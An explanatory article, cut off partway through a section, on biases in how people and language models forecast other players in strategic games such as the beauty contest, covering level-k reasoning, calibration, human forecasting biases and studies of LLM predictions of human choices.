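# Biases in how language models forecast the behaviour of others, compared with human judgement in strategic settings

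## What is a forecast of another player, and when is it biased?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers increasingly use them as agents, which act on someone's behalf to bargain over a price, bid in a market, or play a game against people or other models. The agent's best move depends on what somebody else will do, so it needs to estimate that. Economists have long studied such estimates in people, mostly in small laboratory games with exact rules, and researchers now test language models in the same games.

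In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave 69 of its employees a Claude agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings without human intervention. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how one agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. The buyer's agent, which had announced that it could spend up to $100, offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. Whether $65 was a good proposal depends on how high the buyer's agent would have gone. In a parallel run, where a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted for the seller, the same bike went to the same buyer for $38. The lower price could mean that Haiku underestimated what the other side would pay, or that it estimated this well but bargained badly.

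A forecast is a player's estimate, stated or implied, of what another player will do. Game theorists call it a belief or a conjecture. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) prefers the term "conjecture", because "belief" can also cover uncertainty about other parts of the game. The best response to a forecast is the move that gives the player the best outcome if the forecast is right. Players who move at the same time cannot see each other's choices, so each can respond only to a forecast. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's forecast is correct and every player's move is a best response to it, and therefore to the others' actual moves.

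### The beauty contest game

The beauty contest game is the easiest way to illustrate these definitions. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described newspaper competitions in which readers tried to pick the face closest to the average preference of all competitors. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports laboratory experiments with a numerical version, in which all players choose a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. Whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins a prize, tied winners split it, and everyone else gets nothing. Nagel tried several fractions, and two thirds has become the usual one.

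When the target is two thirds of the average, the only Nash equilibrium is that everybody writes 0. If the highest number anyone writes is above 0, two thirds of the average must be below it. The player who wrote it would have had a better chance of winning with a smaller number, so they were not playing a best response. But writing 0 is wise only if the others will also write 0.

Level-k reasoning is a model of players who stop short of the equilibrium. A level-0 player picks without strategy, and by convention their guess is 50, the average of random picks between 0 and 100. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows.

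These numbers are slightly idealised. Nagel notes that a player's own guess also shifts the average: among sixteen players, the exact reply to fifteen guesses that average 50 is 32.6, not 33.3. Since the prize goes to the closest guess, a player whose fifteen opponents all write 50 wins with any whole number from 14 to 49. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, call two thirds of the expected average a "best guess" because a player may have many best responses.

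They also use a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. In their example, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, whereas a level-2 player in the plain level-k model guesses 22.2. The depth of reasoning a researcher infers from a guess therefore depends partly on which model they use.

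A researcher can also work backwards from a player's move to an implied forecast, by assuming that the move was the best reply to what the player expected. If a player writes 20, the implied forecast is an average of 30, because two thirds of 30 is 20. Suppose the true average is 36, close to the 36.73 in the first round of Nagel's two-thirds sessions. The best guess is then 24, and the player's forecast is 6 points too low. In this game, a forecast that is too low means that the player overrated the others' depth of reasoning. Here the player expected a group slightly past level 1, but a group that averages 36 is slightly short of it.

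### Bias, distance and confidence

A bias is an error that stays in the same direction when averaged over many forecasts, so a single miss of 6 points is not enough to show one. Suppose two players each forecast the average in four games, and the true average is 36 every time.

| Player | Forecasts | Errors | Average error (bias) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, 31, 29, 30 | −6, −5, −7, −6 | −6 | 6 |
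| Ben | 24, 48, 28, 44 | −12, +12, −8, +8 | 0 | 10 |

Ana is biased towards overrating the other players, while Ben is unbiased because his errors cancel. But Ben's mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome regardless of direction, is larger than Ana's, and her forecast is the better one to have for any one of these games. If we average the forecasts of a hundred people like Ben whose errors are independent, those errors mostly cancel, whereas the average forecast of a hundred people like Ana is still 6 points too low.

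Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. If Ana says before each of ten games that she is 90% sure the average will fall below 35, it should do so in about nine of them. If it does so in only five, she is too sure of her forecasts, which is one form of overconfidence. Well-calibrated forecasts are not always useful. If opponents cooperate half the time, a player who puts the chance of cooperation at 50% before every round is perfectly calibrated and unbiased, but cannot tell in which rounds they will cooperate.

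Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, reports poor calibration in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing one particular piece, whose identity is secret and can change during the game. With every move, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, stated how likely each opposing piece was to be the hidden one. The model made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of at least 50%, and only one of those pieces was the hidden one. Joshi points out that part of the gap comes from selection, since pieces that are easy to capture are seldom the hidden one. But the captures were sensible given the model's forecasts, so the fault was in the forecasts.

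Scoring a forecast is harder when the opponent's behaviour is partly random. If a player gives "left" a 70% chance and the opponent goes right, that one round doesn't show that 70% was wrong. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) have language models play hide-and-seek against programmed opponents, which lets the researchers compare each forecast with the true probability. With human opponents, researchers can only estimate that probability from frequencies over many rounds or players.

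### Asking, inferring and decoding

Xie and colleagues also lay out the steps between an opponent's past moves and a payoff. The player uses the past moves to forecast the opponent's next one, finds the best response to that forecast, and makes a move. The opponent's actual move then determines the payoff. A fault at any of these steps can lead to a bad payoff, but luck or an easy game can hide the fault. Researchers have three ways to find out what the forecast itself was.

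An elicited forecast is one that the researcher asks the player to state, usually as a number or a set of probabilities. It may have little to do with the player's move. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-person games and say what they expected their opponents to do. The forecasts and moves were largely inconsistent, and the forecasts showed deeper strategic thinking than the moves did. Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found a closer fit in ten other games, where 67.2% of moves were best responses to the player's own stated forecast.

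The same doubt is stronger for language models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that acts on the probability it states, even if that probability is wrong, from one that acts on a different probability, for instance because training has distorted how it puts probabilities into words. If a model's decision helps to predict the truth even after accounting for its stated probability, the decision drew on information that the statement left out. The paper found such information in decisions on medical diagnosis tasks, which involve no opponent, though the effect was small in the strongest models. The doubt extends to forecasts in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

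Asking players for a forecast can also change how they play. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites the concern that someone paid for correctly forecasting their own test result might fail on purpose to make the forecast come true. Similarly, in a repeated game, where the opponent's next move depends on one's own, a player could steer towards predictable play. Yamin and colleagues ask the model for its forecast in a separate conversation so that the answer cannot affect the decision, but the forecast and decision then come from different runs. Joshi collects both in a single reply, so they come from the same run, but one can influence the other.

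Researchers can instead infer the forecast from the move, as in the example of the guess of 20. They don't need to ask the player anything, but they must assume that the player replied well to the forecast. They cannot tell from the move alone whether the forecast was wrong or the player replied poorly to a correct one. The player who wrote 20 may have expected 30 and multiplied correctly, or expected 36 and multiplied wrongly. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found such mistakes when they told models exactly how deeply their opponents reasoned, so that the models had no need to forecast. In the beauty contest, the models' remaining errors came mainly from arithmetic.

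The inference also depends on the researcher knowing what the player wants. Experimenters can pay people for winning, but Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model a credible stake, so a model that cooperates may expect the other player to cooperate or may simply favour cooperating.

Many moves are also consistent with a wide range of forecasts. In hide-and-seek, a seeker who looks left must have thought left more likely than right, but we cannot tell from the move whether the seeker put the chance at 51% or 99%. Some moves are consistent with almost any forecast. In repeated games of cooperation and defection, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model facing an opponent who played at random identified that opponent correctly only 26% of the time. The model still chose the optimal action 87% of the time, because constant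 defection is safe against an unknown opponent. One remedy is to collect forecasts along with moves. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) does this with people, and assigns levels based on the strategies they choose and the strategies they expect of others.

A language model's forecast can also be decoded from its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, recorded activations just before a model chose its move. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict a fact about the opponent from those numbers, such as how often the opponent plays each move, and tested it on games not used in the fitting. The decoded forecasts were mostly more accurate than the ones the models stated.

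The researchers fit the probe to the true answers, so it recovers the best information that a linear formula can extract from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it moves. A linear probe can hide bias because it normally includes a constant term, and fitting that term cancels any constant error. If a model's activations put every group's average 6 points too low, the probe would learn to add the 6 points back. The method also requires access to the inside of the model, which the companies behind most leading models do not give to outsiders.

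### What the forecast should match

A forecast is judged against what the other players actually did, what rational players would have done, or what human forecasters predicted. These benchmarks can differ widely. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) reports a two-person game with three possible moves, R, B and Y, in which people chose a move and stated their forecasts.

| Move | Nash equilibrium | What players did | What players forecast, on average |
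|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100% | 7% | 13% |
| B | 0% | 71% | 53% |
| Y | 0% | 22% | 34% |

A language model that forecast R with certainty would agree with the equilibrium but be wrong about 93 players in 100. If it instead gave B a probability of 53%, it would match the human forecasts and underestimate B by 18 percentage points. An accurate forecast would give B 71%, which differs from both the equilibrium and the human forecasts. A model's forecasts can therefore be "human-like" or "rational" and still be inaccurate.

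The human forecasts in this game were inaccurate, but the errors were harmless because B is the best response both to the average forecast and to what the players actually did. Goeree and García-Pola call such forecasts "consequentially unbiased" and found that 78% of the forecasts they observed were of this kind. An error of the same size costs money only when it makes a different move the best response to the forecast.

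The choice of benchmark matters just as much in the beauty contest. Kader and Lee compare six language models with the equilibrium and with human players, and count deeper reasoning as greater sophistication. But in a group that averages 36, a guess of 0, which reflects the deepest possible reasoning, loses to a guess of 24. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli note more generally that a player who follows only the equilibrium may respond poorly to people who reason just one or two steps. The right forecast also depends on who the opponents are. A guess of 24 is excellent against Nagel's players but loses against models that all guess 0.

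## What mistakes do people make when they forecast others?

People make consistent errors when they forecast one another, but the direction of the error depends on the task. In games that reward a long chain of reasoning, players usually underestimate how far others will reason. In games where one player hands over money that the other could keep, players overestimate how many people will keep it. People also tend to assume that others know what they know and would choose as they do.

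### How far do others think ahead?

In the two-thirds sessions of Nagel's beauty contest, 67 players in four groups played four rounds without talking to each other, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. In the first round, nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, the level-1 and level-2 guesses, and at most one in ten players reasoned beyond level 2.

The median guess in the four groups ranged from 28 to 35. If these guesses were best replies, the typical player expected an average between 42 and 53, which is 9 to 15 points above their group's true average. Players therefore underestimated how far others would reason. But the error was far from universal, since roughly a quarter of players guessed close to 25, which was about the best guess across all four groups.

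Guesses fell quickly once players saw the results, and by the fourth round the median guess was between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that players had begun to reason more deeply. Most still went about two steps or fewer below the previous round's average. She suggests that they instead corrected their last mistake. Someone who had guessed too high relative to the target made a larger cut the next time. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

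Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explicitly assume that players underrate others. Each player knows the correct proportions of those who think fewer steps ahead than they do, but ignores everyone else. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that depends only on the average. An average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. In the beauty contest, that average gives the following forecasts.

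| Steps of thinking | Share of players | Average they expect | Their guess | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | no forecast | random, 50 on average | – |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 | +16.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 | +6.5 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 | +2.4 |

The true average in this example is 33.5, so everyone who makes a forecast expects too high a number. The error shrinks with each extra step because deeper thinkers leave out fewer of the other players. A two-step player ignores the 44% of the group who think at least two steps ahead, while a three-step player ignores only 19%.

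Many other groups have guessed far above 0. Camerer and colleagues list average guesses of 37.9 for chief executives, 37.0 for a group of 80-year-olds, 24.3 for portfolio managers and 23.0 for several thousand newspaper readers. Even game theorists averaged 19.1, so one who guessed 0 would have been well below the target of 12.7. Across 24 data sets, the estimated number of steps ranged from 0 to almost 5, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30.

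Players also underrate each other in games that don't require a long chain of reasoning. Camerer and colleagues discuss a two-person game in which the first player has a move that earns the most points whatever the other does, and 92% of first players chose it. Against that move, the second player earns 66 points by going left and 31 by going right. 36% of second players went right, which is the better choice only if the first player picks at random. Some of them may have been picking at random, but the rest played as if their opponent could not spot an obviously good move.

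Stated forecasts can show the same error directly, by being too close to an even split. In one of Goeree and García-Pola's games, 88% of players chose the same move, but the average forecast for that move was 52%. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) tested a model in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs, and found evidence of this underestimation in some games but not all.

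### Is it the forecast or the player's own reasoning?

A high guess in the beauty contest doesn't always mean that a player has a low opinion of the others. About 10% of players in Nagel's two-thirds game chose a number above 67, which can't be the best reply to any forecast because two thirds of the average is never more than 66.7. These players had misunderstood the game or weren't trying to win.

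The two-person version separates the two explanations because a player needs no forecast to play it well. Two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 always wins or ties. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, gave 72 students two such games, and only six wrote 0 in both. Much of the shallow play in larger groups could therefore come from people's own difficulty with the game. A player who has worked out that 0 is the equilibrium may also make a high forecast because they correctly expect that most others have not.

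People's forecasts of their opponents affect how they play. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. The players' own reasoning ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must reflect what they expected of their opponents.

Researchers also disagree about whether level-k describes people's forecasts. Goeree and García-Pola show that in some simple games, the model can fit any result if researchers are free to choose the mixture of levels, so it can't be refuted. When they compared the forecasts the model predicts with the ones people stated, they rejected the model in every game they report. The claim that people reason in levels is therefore much less secure than the finding that people guess high in beauty contests, which is well replicated.

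Shallow forecasts can also be accurate if the other players think shallowly too. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with over 1,000 people and 121 board games, most of them new to the participants. Some people played the games, and others watched and judged which moves a first-time player was likely to make. A computer model that looks only one move ahead accounted well for both the moves and the predictions. A forecaster who assumed expert play would have done worse with these beginners.

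### Forecasts that do not match moves

Researchers can't measure a bias simply by asking people for their forecasts, because people often don't act on the forecasts they state. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that players failed to choose the best response to their own forecasts in almost half of the games. Even with a statistical model that allowed for random slips, they rejected the hypothesis that players' stated forecasts and moves reflected the same underlying forecasts.

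Later experiments have found the mismatch again, though its size varies. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven studies in which 52% to 89% of moves were best responses to the player's own forecast. The highest figure comes from games with only two moves, where random choices would score 50%. Helping people to think doesn't seem to remove the mismatch. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, took players through structured deliberation before they chose, and only just over half of the choices fitted their stated values and forecasts.

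Wolff and Folli suspected that people are unsure of their forecasts. They asked 55 participants to choose one of four boxes, 24 times, and paid them €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly drawn person had chosen in an earlier experiment. Before each choice, participants saw from none to all 360 of the earlier choices. About 68% of choices were best responses to the participant's forecast, compared with 25% for random picks, and the amount of information made no overall difference.

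Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which a person has a range of plausible forecasts and draws a new one each time they need it. In their example, someone betting on a football match might put their team's chances at 60% during the conversation and 33% on the way home. Information that confirms the person's first impression narrows the range, but information that contradicts it can widen it, so the two effects can cancel out. In a further experiment, they asked people for the same forecast twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information, and people often gave different answers.

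This account explains why forecasts and moves disagree. It doesn't explain why Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players thought more deeply when forecasting than when moving, because random draws from one range should make forecasts deeper than moves as often as shallower. Being asked for a forecast may make people think harder. Camerer and colleagues report that players sometimes reason further when an experimenter asks what they expect others to do. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking had mostly insignificant effects on later moves, so any extra thought may change the forecast without changing the move.

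### Projecting one's own choices

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) reported four studies in which people thought their own responses were relatively common. In the best-known study, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated on average that 62% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33%. People also took a choice that differed from their own as a sign of the other person's character, but saw their own choice as ordinary.

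The two groups were estimating the same percentage, so the 29-point gap shows that at least one of them was wrong, but not which one. If 60% of students would agree, for example, those who agreed were almost exactly right and those who refused guessed far too low. So the false consensus effect is a difference between two groups of forecasters, and a researcher needs the true percentage to find the bias within each group.

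The false consensus effect is well established. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, an educational overview, reports that it was reliable across 115 hypothesis tests and persisted after people received accurate information about others. Researchers disagree about whether it is irrational, because someone who knows nothing else about a group can reasonably treat their own choice as evidence of what others would choose.

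The effect also appears in games of cooperation. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) found in *Behavior, Communication, and Assumptions About Other People's Behavior in a Commons Dilemma Situation* that cooperators expected more cooperation from others than defectors did. The cause is harder to identify here than in the sandwich-board study. Cooperators may have projected their own choice onto others, or cooperated because they expected others to.

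### Projecting one's own knowledge

People who know something find it hard to predict the behaviour of people who don't. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) named this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They showed participants the actual earnings of several companies and asked them to predict what less informed people had forecast. The predictions were biased towards the actual earnings. When participants traded on their estimates in a market, the bias shrank by about half.

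In her 1990 dissertation at Stanford University, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song and predict whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but the listeners named only 3 of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and did not allow enough for the listeners hearing only taps.

In *The Biases of Others*, Danz, Madarász and Wang (2018) studied this error in a game where one group tried to solve visual puzzles and another forecast how often the first group would succeed. Forecasters who had seen the solutions expected too many successes. The solvers partly anticipated this bias, and expected forecasters who had seen the solutions to predict more successes than those who had not.

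The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one test of it, participants know that somebody has moved an object and judge where someone who did not see the move will look for it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated this task several times in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* and found a smaller effect than the original experiment did.

### Missing what a move reveals

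People make a related mistake when the other player has the private knowledge. Suppose a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the buyer makes a single offer. A buyer might offer 60 because the average company is worth 50 to the owner and 75 to the buyer. This overlooks that the owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. On average, companies sold at that price are worth 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15.

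The same calculation gives an expected loss for every positive offer, so the best offer is 0. When Samuelson and Bazerman gave people this problem in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1985), most offered between 50 and 75.

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) gives a general model of this mistake. Its players correctly forecast how often others make each move, but underestimate how much the move depends on what the others know. The size of the error is χ (chi), which is 0 for a player who fully accounts for this link and 1 for a player who ignores it. In the company example, a buyer with χ = 1 expects a company bought for 60 to be worth 75, while a buyer with χ = 0 correctly expects 45. The offer looks profitable to any buyer with χ above one half.

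Researchers dispute whether this is an error about other people. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, turned the company problem into a task without a human seller, so participants had nobody's behaviour to misjudge. Many still overpaid, which suggests that part of the error comes from a general difficulty with reasoning about what will be true if an offer succeeds.

### Overrating oneself against others

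Competitors have to forecast their rivals' skill as well as their moves. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that earlier research had often mixed up. People can overrate their own performance, overrate their rank among others, or be too sure that their estimates are right.

On hard tasks, people tend to overrate their score but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underrate their score but think they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so both estimates shift towards what they expected beforehand, the estimate for others more so. Suppose everyone gets 9 out of 10 on an easy quiz. Someone who guesses 8 for themselves and 7 for the others has underrated everybody but believes they did better than the others.

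Excess certainty is the most consistent of the three errors. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range contains it far less than 90% of the time.

In market entry games, people can lose money by misjudging their rank. In the simplest version, players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Skill doesn't matter, so players need to forecast only how many others will enter. Camerer and colleagues report that the number who enter is very close to the equilibrium, even when people play only once.

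Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, added skill to a market entry game. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10, so entrants lost money as a group if their number exceeded capacity by more than five. Ranks depended on a random draw in some rounds and on a quiz or puzzles in others. More people entered when ranks depended on skill, and the difference was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count.

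The players also forecast how many others would enter, and these forecasts were reasonably good. Many entered even when they expected the group as a whole to lose money. They misjudged how good the other entrants were, because they did not consider that a contest of skill attracts people who are confident in theirs.

The direction of this error depends on the task, as Moore and Healy's results would suggest. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, found that too many people entered contests when the task was easy, but not when it was difficult. Excess entry is therefore weak evidence that people generally underrate their competitors.

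### Expecting too little trustworthiness

In a trust game, the first player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a stranger. If they hand it over, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger either returns a share or keeps everything. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of people who had played the stranger's role and asked which of them would return money. Participants underestimated how many would, and paying them for accurate answers did not remove the error.

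Fetchenhauer and Dunning trace this pessimism to uneven feedback. People learn of their mistake when they trust someone dishonest, but not when they refuse to trust someone honest. When the researchers showed participants what every stranger had done, including those the participants had not trusted, their forecasts became less pessimistic.

In an earlier paper, *Do People Trust Too Much or Too Little?* (2009), Fetchenhauer and Dunning found that participants in this game handed over money more often than their low expectations justified. A researcher who inferred forecasts from these moves would conclude that participants thought well of strangers, although their stated forecasts were too pessimistic.

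### Expecting too much rationality

When people explain others' choices, they often assume that those others had good reasons. In *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person choosing liked a particular item. The rankings matched a model that works backwards from a choice to the preferences that would make it sensible. But in another experiment, participants did not expect others to pick the best option every time. These results show that people use rational choice as a guide to what others want, but not that they overrate others' rationality.

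Gambles provide more direct evidence of overrating. A person who cares only about the average payout is called risk-neutral, but many people avoid some risks and seek others. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences under Risk*, found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral, the textbook answer, than those others really are. In the beauty contest, by contrast, forecasts are usually too far from the textbook answer.

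People can also overrate a machine. In a study by Barak and Costa-Gomes, students played a three-person beauty contest against two other students, and then against ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2). They wrote 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models, and those who wrote 0 against the models often mentioned the models' reasoning ability. Both models had written 50, the number expected from a player with no strategy. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, since any whole number below 50 beats two opponents who both write 50.

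These errors can bias the same person's forecasts in opposite directions. Someone who has seen the answers to a puzzle may overestimate how easily a rival will solve it, yet underrate that rival's skill when deciding whether to compete.

| Bias | Direction of the error | Game or task that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating others' depth of reasoning | Expects an average guess that is too high | Beauty contest |
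| Underrating others' response to payoffs | Gives the most popular move too low a probability | Some two-person games played once |
| Moves that lag behind forecasts | Moves show shallower thinking than the player's stated forecasts | Two-person games with three moves each |
| False consensus effect | Thinks a choice more common than people who chose otherwise do | Sandwich-board request, games of cooperation |
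| Curse of knowledge | Expects others to know or solve too much | Forecasts of others' success at puzzles |
| Neglect of what moves reveal | Treats a move as less informative than it is | Offers for a company of unknown value |
| Overrating one's rank | Expects rivals to be too weak on easy tasks, and often too strong on hard ones | Market entry based on skill |
| Excess certainty | Gives ranges that are too narrow | Quiz questions with 90% ranges |
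| Underrating trustworthiness | Expects too few people to return money | Trust game |
| Overrating rationality | Expects choices too close to risk-neutral | Choices between gambles |

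## Do language models expect people to be more rational than they are?

Language models, at least those from 2024, expect people to choose between gambles more rationally than people actually do. The evidence from games is less clear. In the beauty contest, language models usually choose lower numbers than people do, but a lower number is often the better guess, and a model that plays for itself may not be forecasting people.

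### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a collection of more than 13,000 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Their rational benchmark was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble that pays $14 or nothing with equal chances has a higher expected value ($7) than a certain $6, but many people would take the $6.

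The models either answered at once or wrote a chain of thought first. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "choose the higher expected value", where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.93 for GPT-4-Turbo, 0.80 for Llama 3 70B, 0.76 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for the small Llama 3 8B. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the same rule, so all five models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they did. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's real choices.

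GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. The same calculation for people suggests that the majority chose that gamble in about 74%. Both figures come from the squared error between the choices and the expected-value rule. When each gives one answer per problem, this error is the share of problems on which they disagree, which was 2.8% for GPT-4o.

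Chain of thought slightly raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices but increased its squared error.

| Model | Correlation with people, without and with chain of thought | Squared error, without and with chain of thought | Answers per problem without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.128, 0.197 | 15 to 33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.114, 0.163 | 15 to 33 |
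| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.137, 0.160 | 15 to 33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.199, 0.164 | 1 |

The last column probably explains this. When GPT-4-Turbo answered without a chain of thought, Liu and colleagues asked it for a prediction many times and used the share of answers that favoured each gamble. With a chain of thought, they asked only once, so the forecast was always 0% or 100%. If 70% of people chose the first gamble, a forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0025, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.09. Correlation doesn't penalise forecasts for being too extreme, as long as they are higher for the gambles that more people chose. So GPT-4-Turbo could get better at picking the popular gamble and still end up further from the true percentages. GPT-4o gave one answer per problem in both conditions, and its squared error fell with a chain of thought.

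The researchers tested 1,000 problems with a setting that allows varied answers, but with a chain of thought the models still gave the same answer to each problem every time, so asking more often would not have fixed the problem. Besides expecting the typical person to be too rational, the models expected everyone to choose alike. This second error shrank when the researchers asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble. With a chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo's squared error on that question was 0.120, lower than in either condition of the first task, though its forecasts still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value.

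Without a chain of thought, the predictions were noisier and matched neither people's choices nor expected value well. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers in this condition. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated people as roughly rational but sometimes ignored the probabilities, giving a 1% chance the same weight as a 99% chance.

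The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. With a chain of thought, these predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the real human choices, compared with between 0.53 and 0.55 when GPT-4o predicted the choices of men and women of various ages. GPT-4o predicted less rational choices for the monkey than for people, which brought its predictions closer to what people actually chose.

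Two details of the set-up make the gap harder to interpret. The prompt told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages them to calculate expected value. It also explained that participants received 10% of their payoff as a bonus, but never less than $0. A participant who cared only about the bonus could sensibly ignore the size of any loss, so some choices that went against expected value may have been reasonable. The models still forecast those choices incorrectly, but some of their errors may not be cases of expecting people to be more rational than they are.

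Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the same choices, so their experiment doesn't show whether people or models would have erred by more. People would probably have erred in the same direction, because Faro and Rottenstreich found that people also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others really are.

### Inferring what people want

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models saw a person's choice and judged what the person liked, rather than predicting a choice from its payoffs. The experiment used the 47 choices that Jern and colleagues had given to human participants. In one, somebody takes a bag with a single black candy over a bag with four other colours, and in another, somebody takes a bag that contains a black candy because it is the only bag on offer. The first choice is much stronger evidence that the person likes black candy.

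The researchers showed the language models all 1,081 pairs of choices, asked which choice in each pair was stronger evidence of a preference, and combined the answers into a ranking. When GPT-4o used a chain of thought, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. It also had correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 with two mathematical models of rational inference, and the human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with both.

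In these mathematical models, the chance that a person picks option j depends on the total value U of the items in each option:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_n))

If one bag is worth 2 to somebody and the other is worth 1, that person picks the better bag 73% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the values that would make an observed choice likely. "Rational" here means only that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The 0.97 match is therefore evidence of a weaker assumption than the one GPT-4o made about gambles, where it expected people to follow expected value almost every time.

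GPT-4o also matched people where they departed from the theory. Some participants had judged choices between electric shocks instead of candies, which is harder because every item is unpleasant. GPT-4o's ranking of these choices correlated at 0.87 with the human ranking but at most 0.74 with the rational models. So GPT-4o seems to have learned how people judge each other, including the parts that the theory does not capture. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's account of human behaviour can therefore convince human readers even when its predictions are wrong, because they make the same assumption about other people.

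In the experiments with gambles and bags of candy, however, the person choosing had no opponent, so nobody had to forecast how one person would respond to another. The models are also old, as the researchers ran the second experiment in April and May 2024, when GPT-4o had just appeared.

### Playing the beauty contest against people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in a game. They reproduced 16 scenarios from five earlier beauty contest experiments with people, replacing one participant with a language model. The scenarios differed in the target fraction, the number of players and the kind of people the model was told it was facing. Five models each gave 50 answers per scenario, for a total of 4,000.

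Six of the scenarios had a published human average, which gives 30 comparisons across the five models. In 27 of them, the model's average guess was significantly lower than the human average. In the two-thirds game with Nagel's students, who averaged 36.7, the models averaged between 2.8 and 22.2. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

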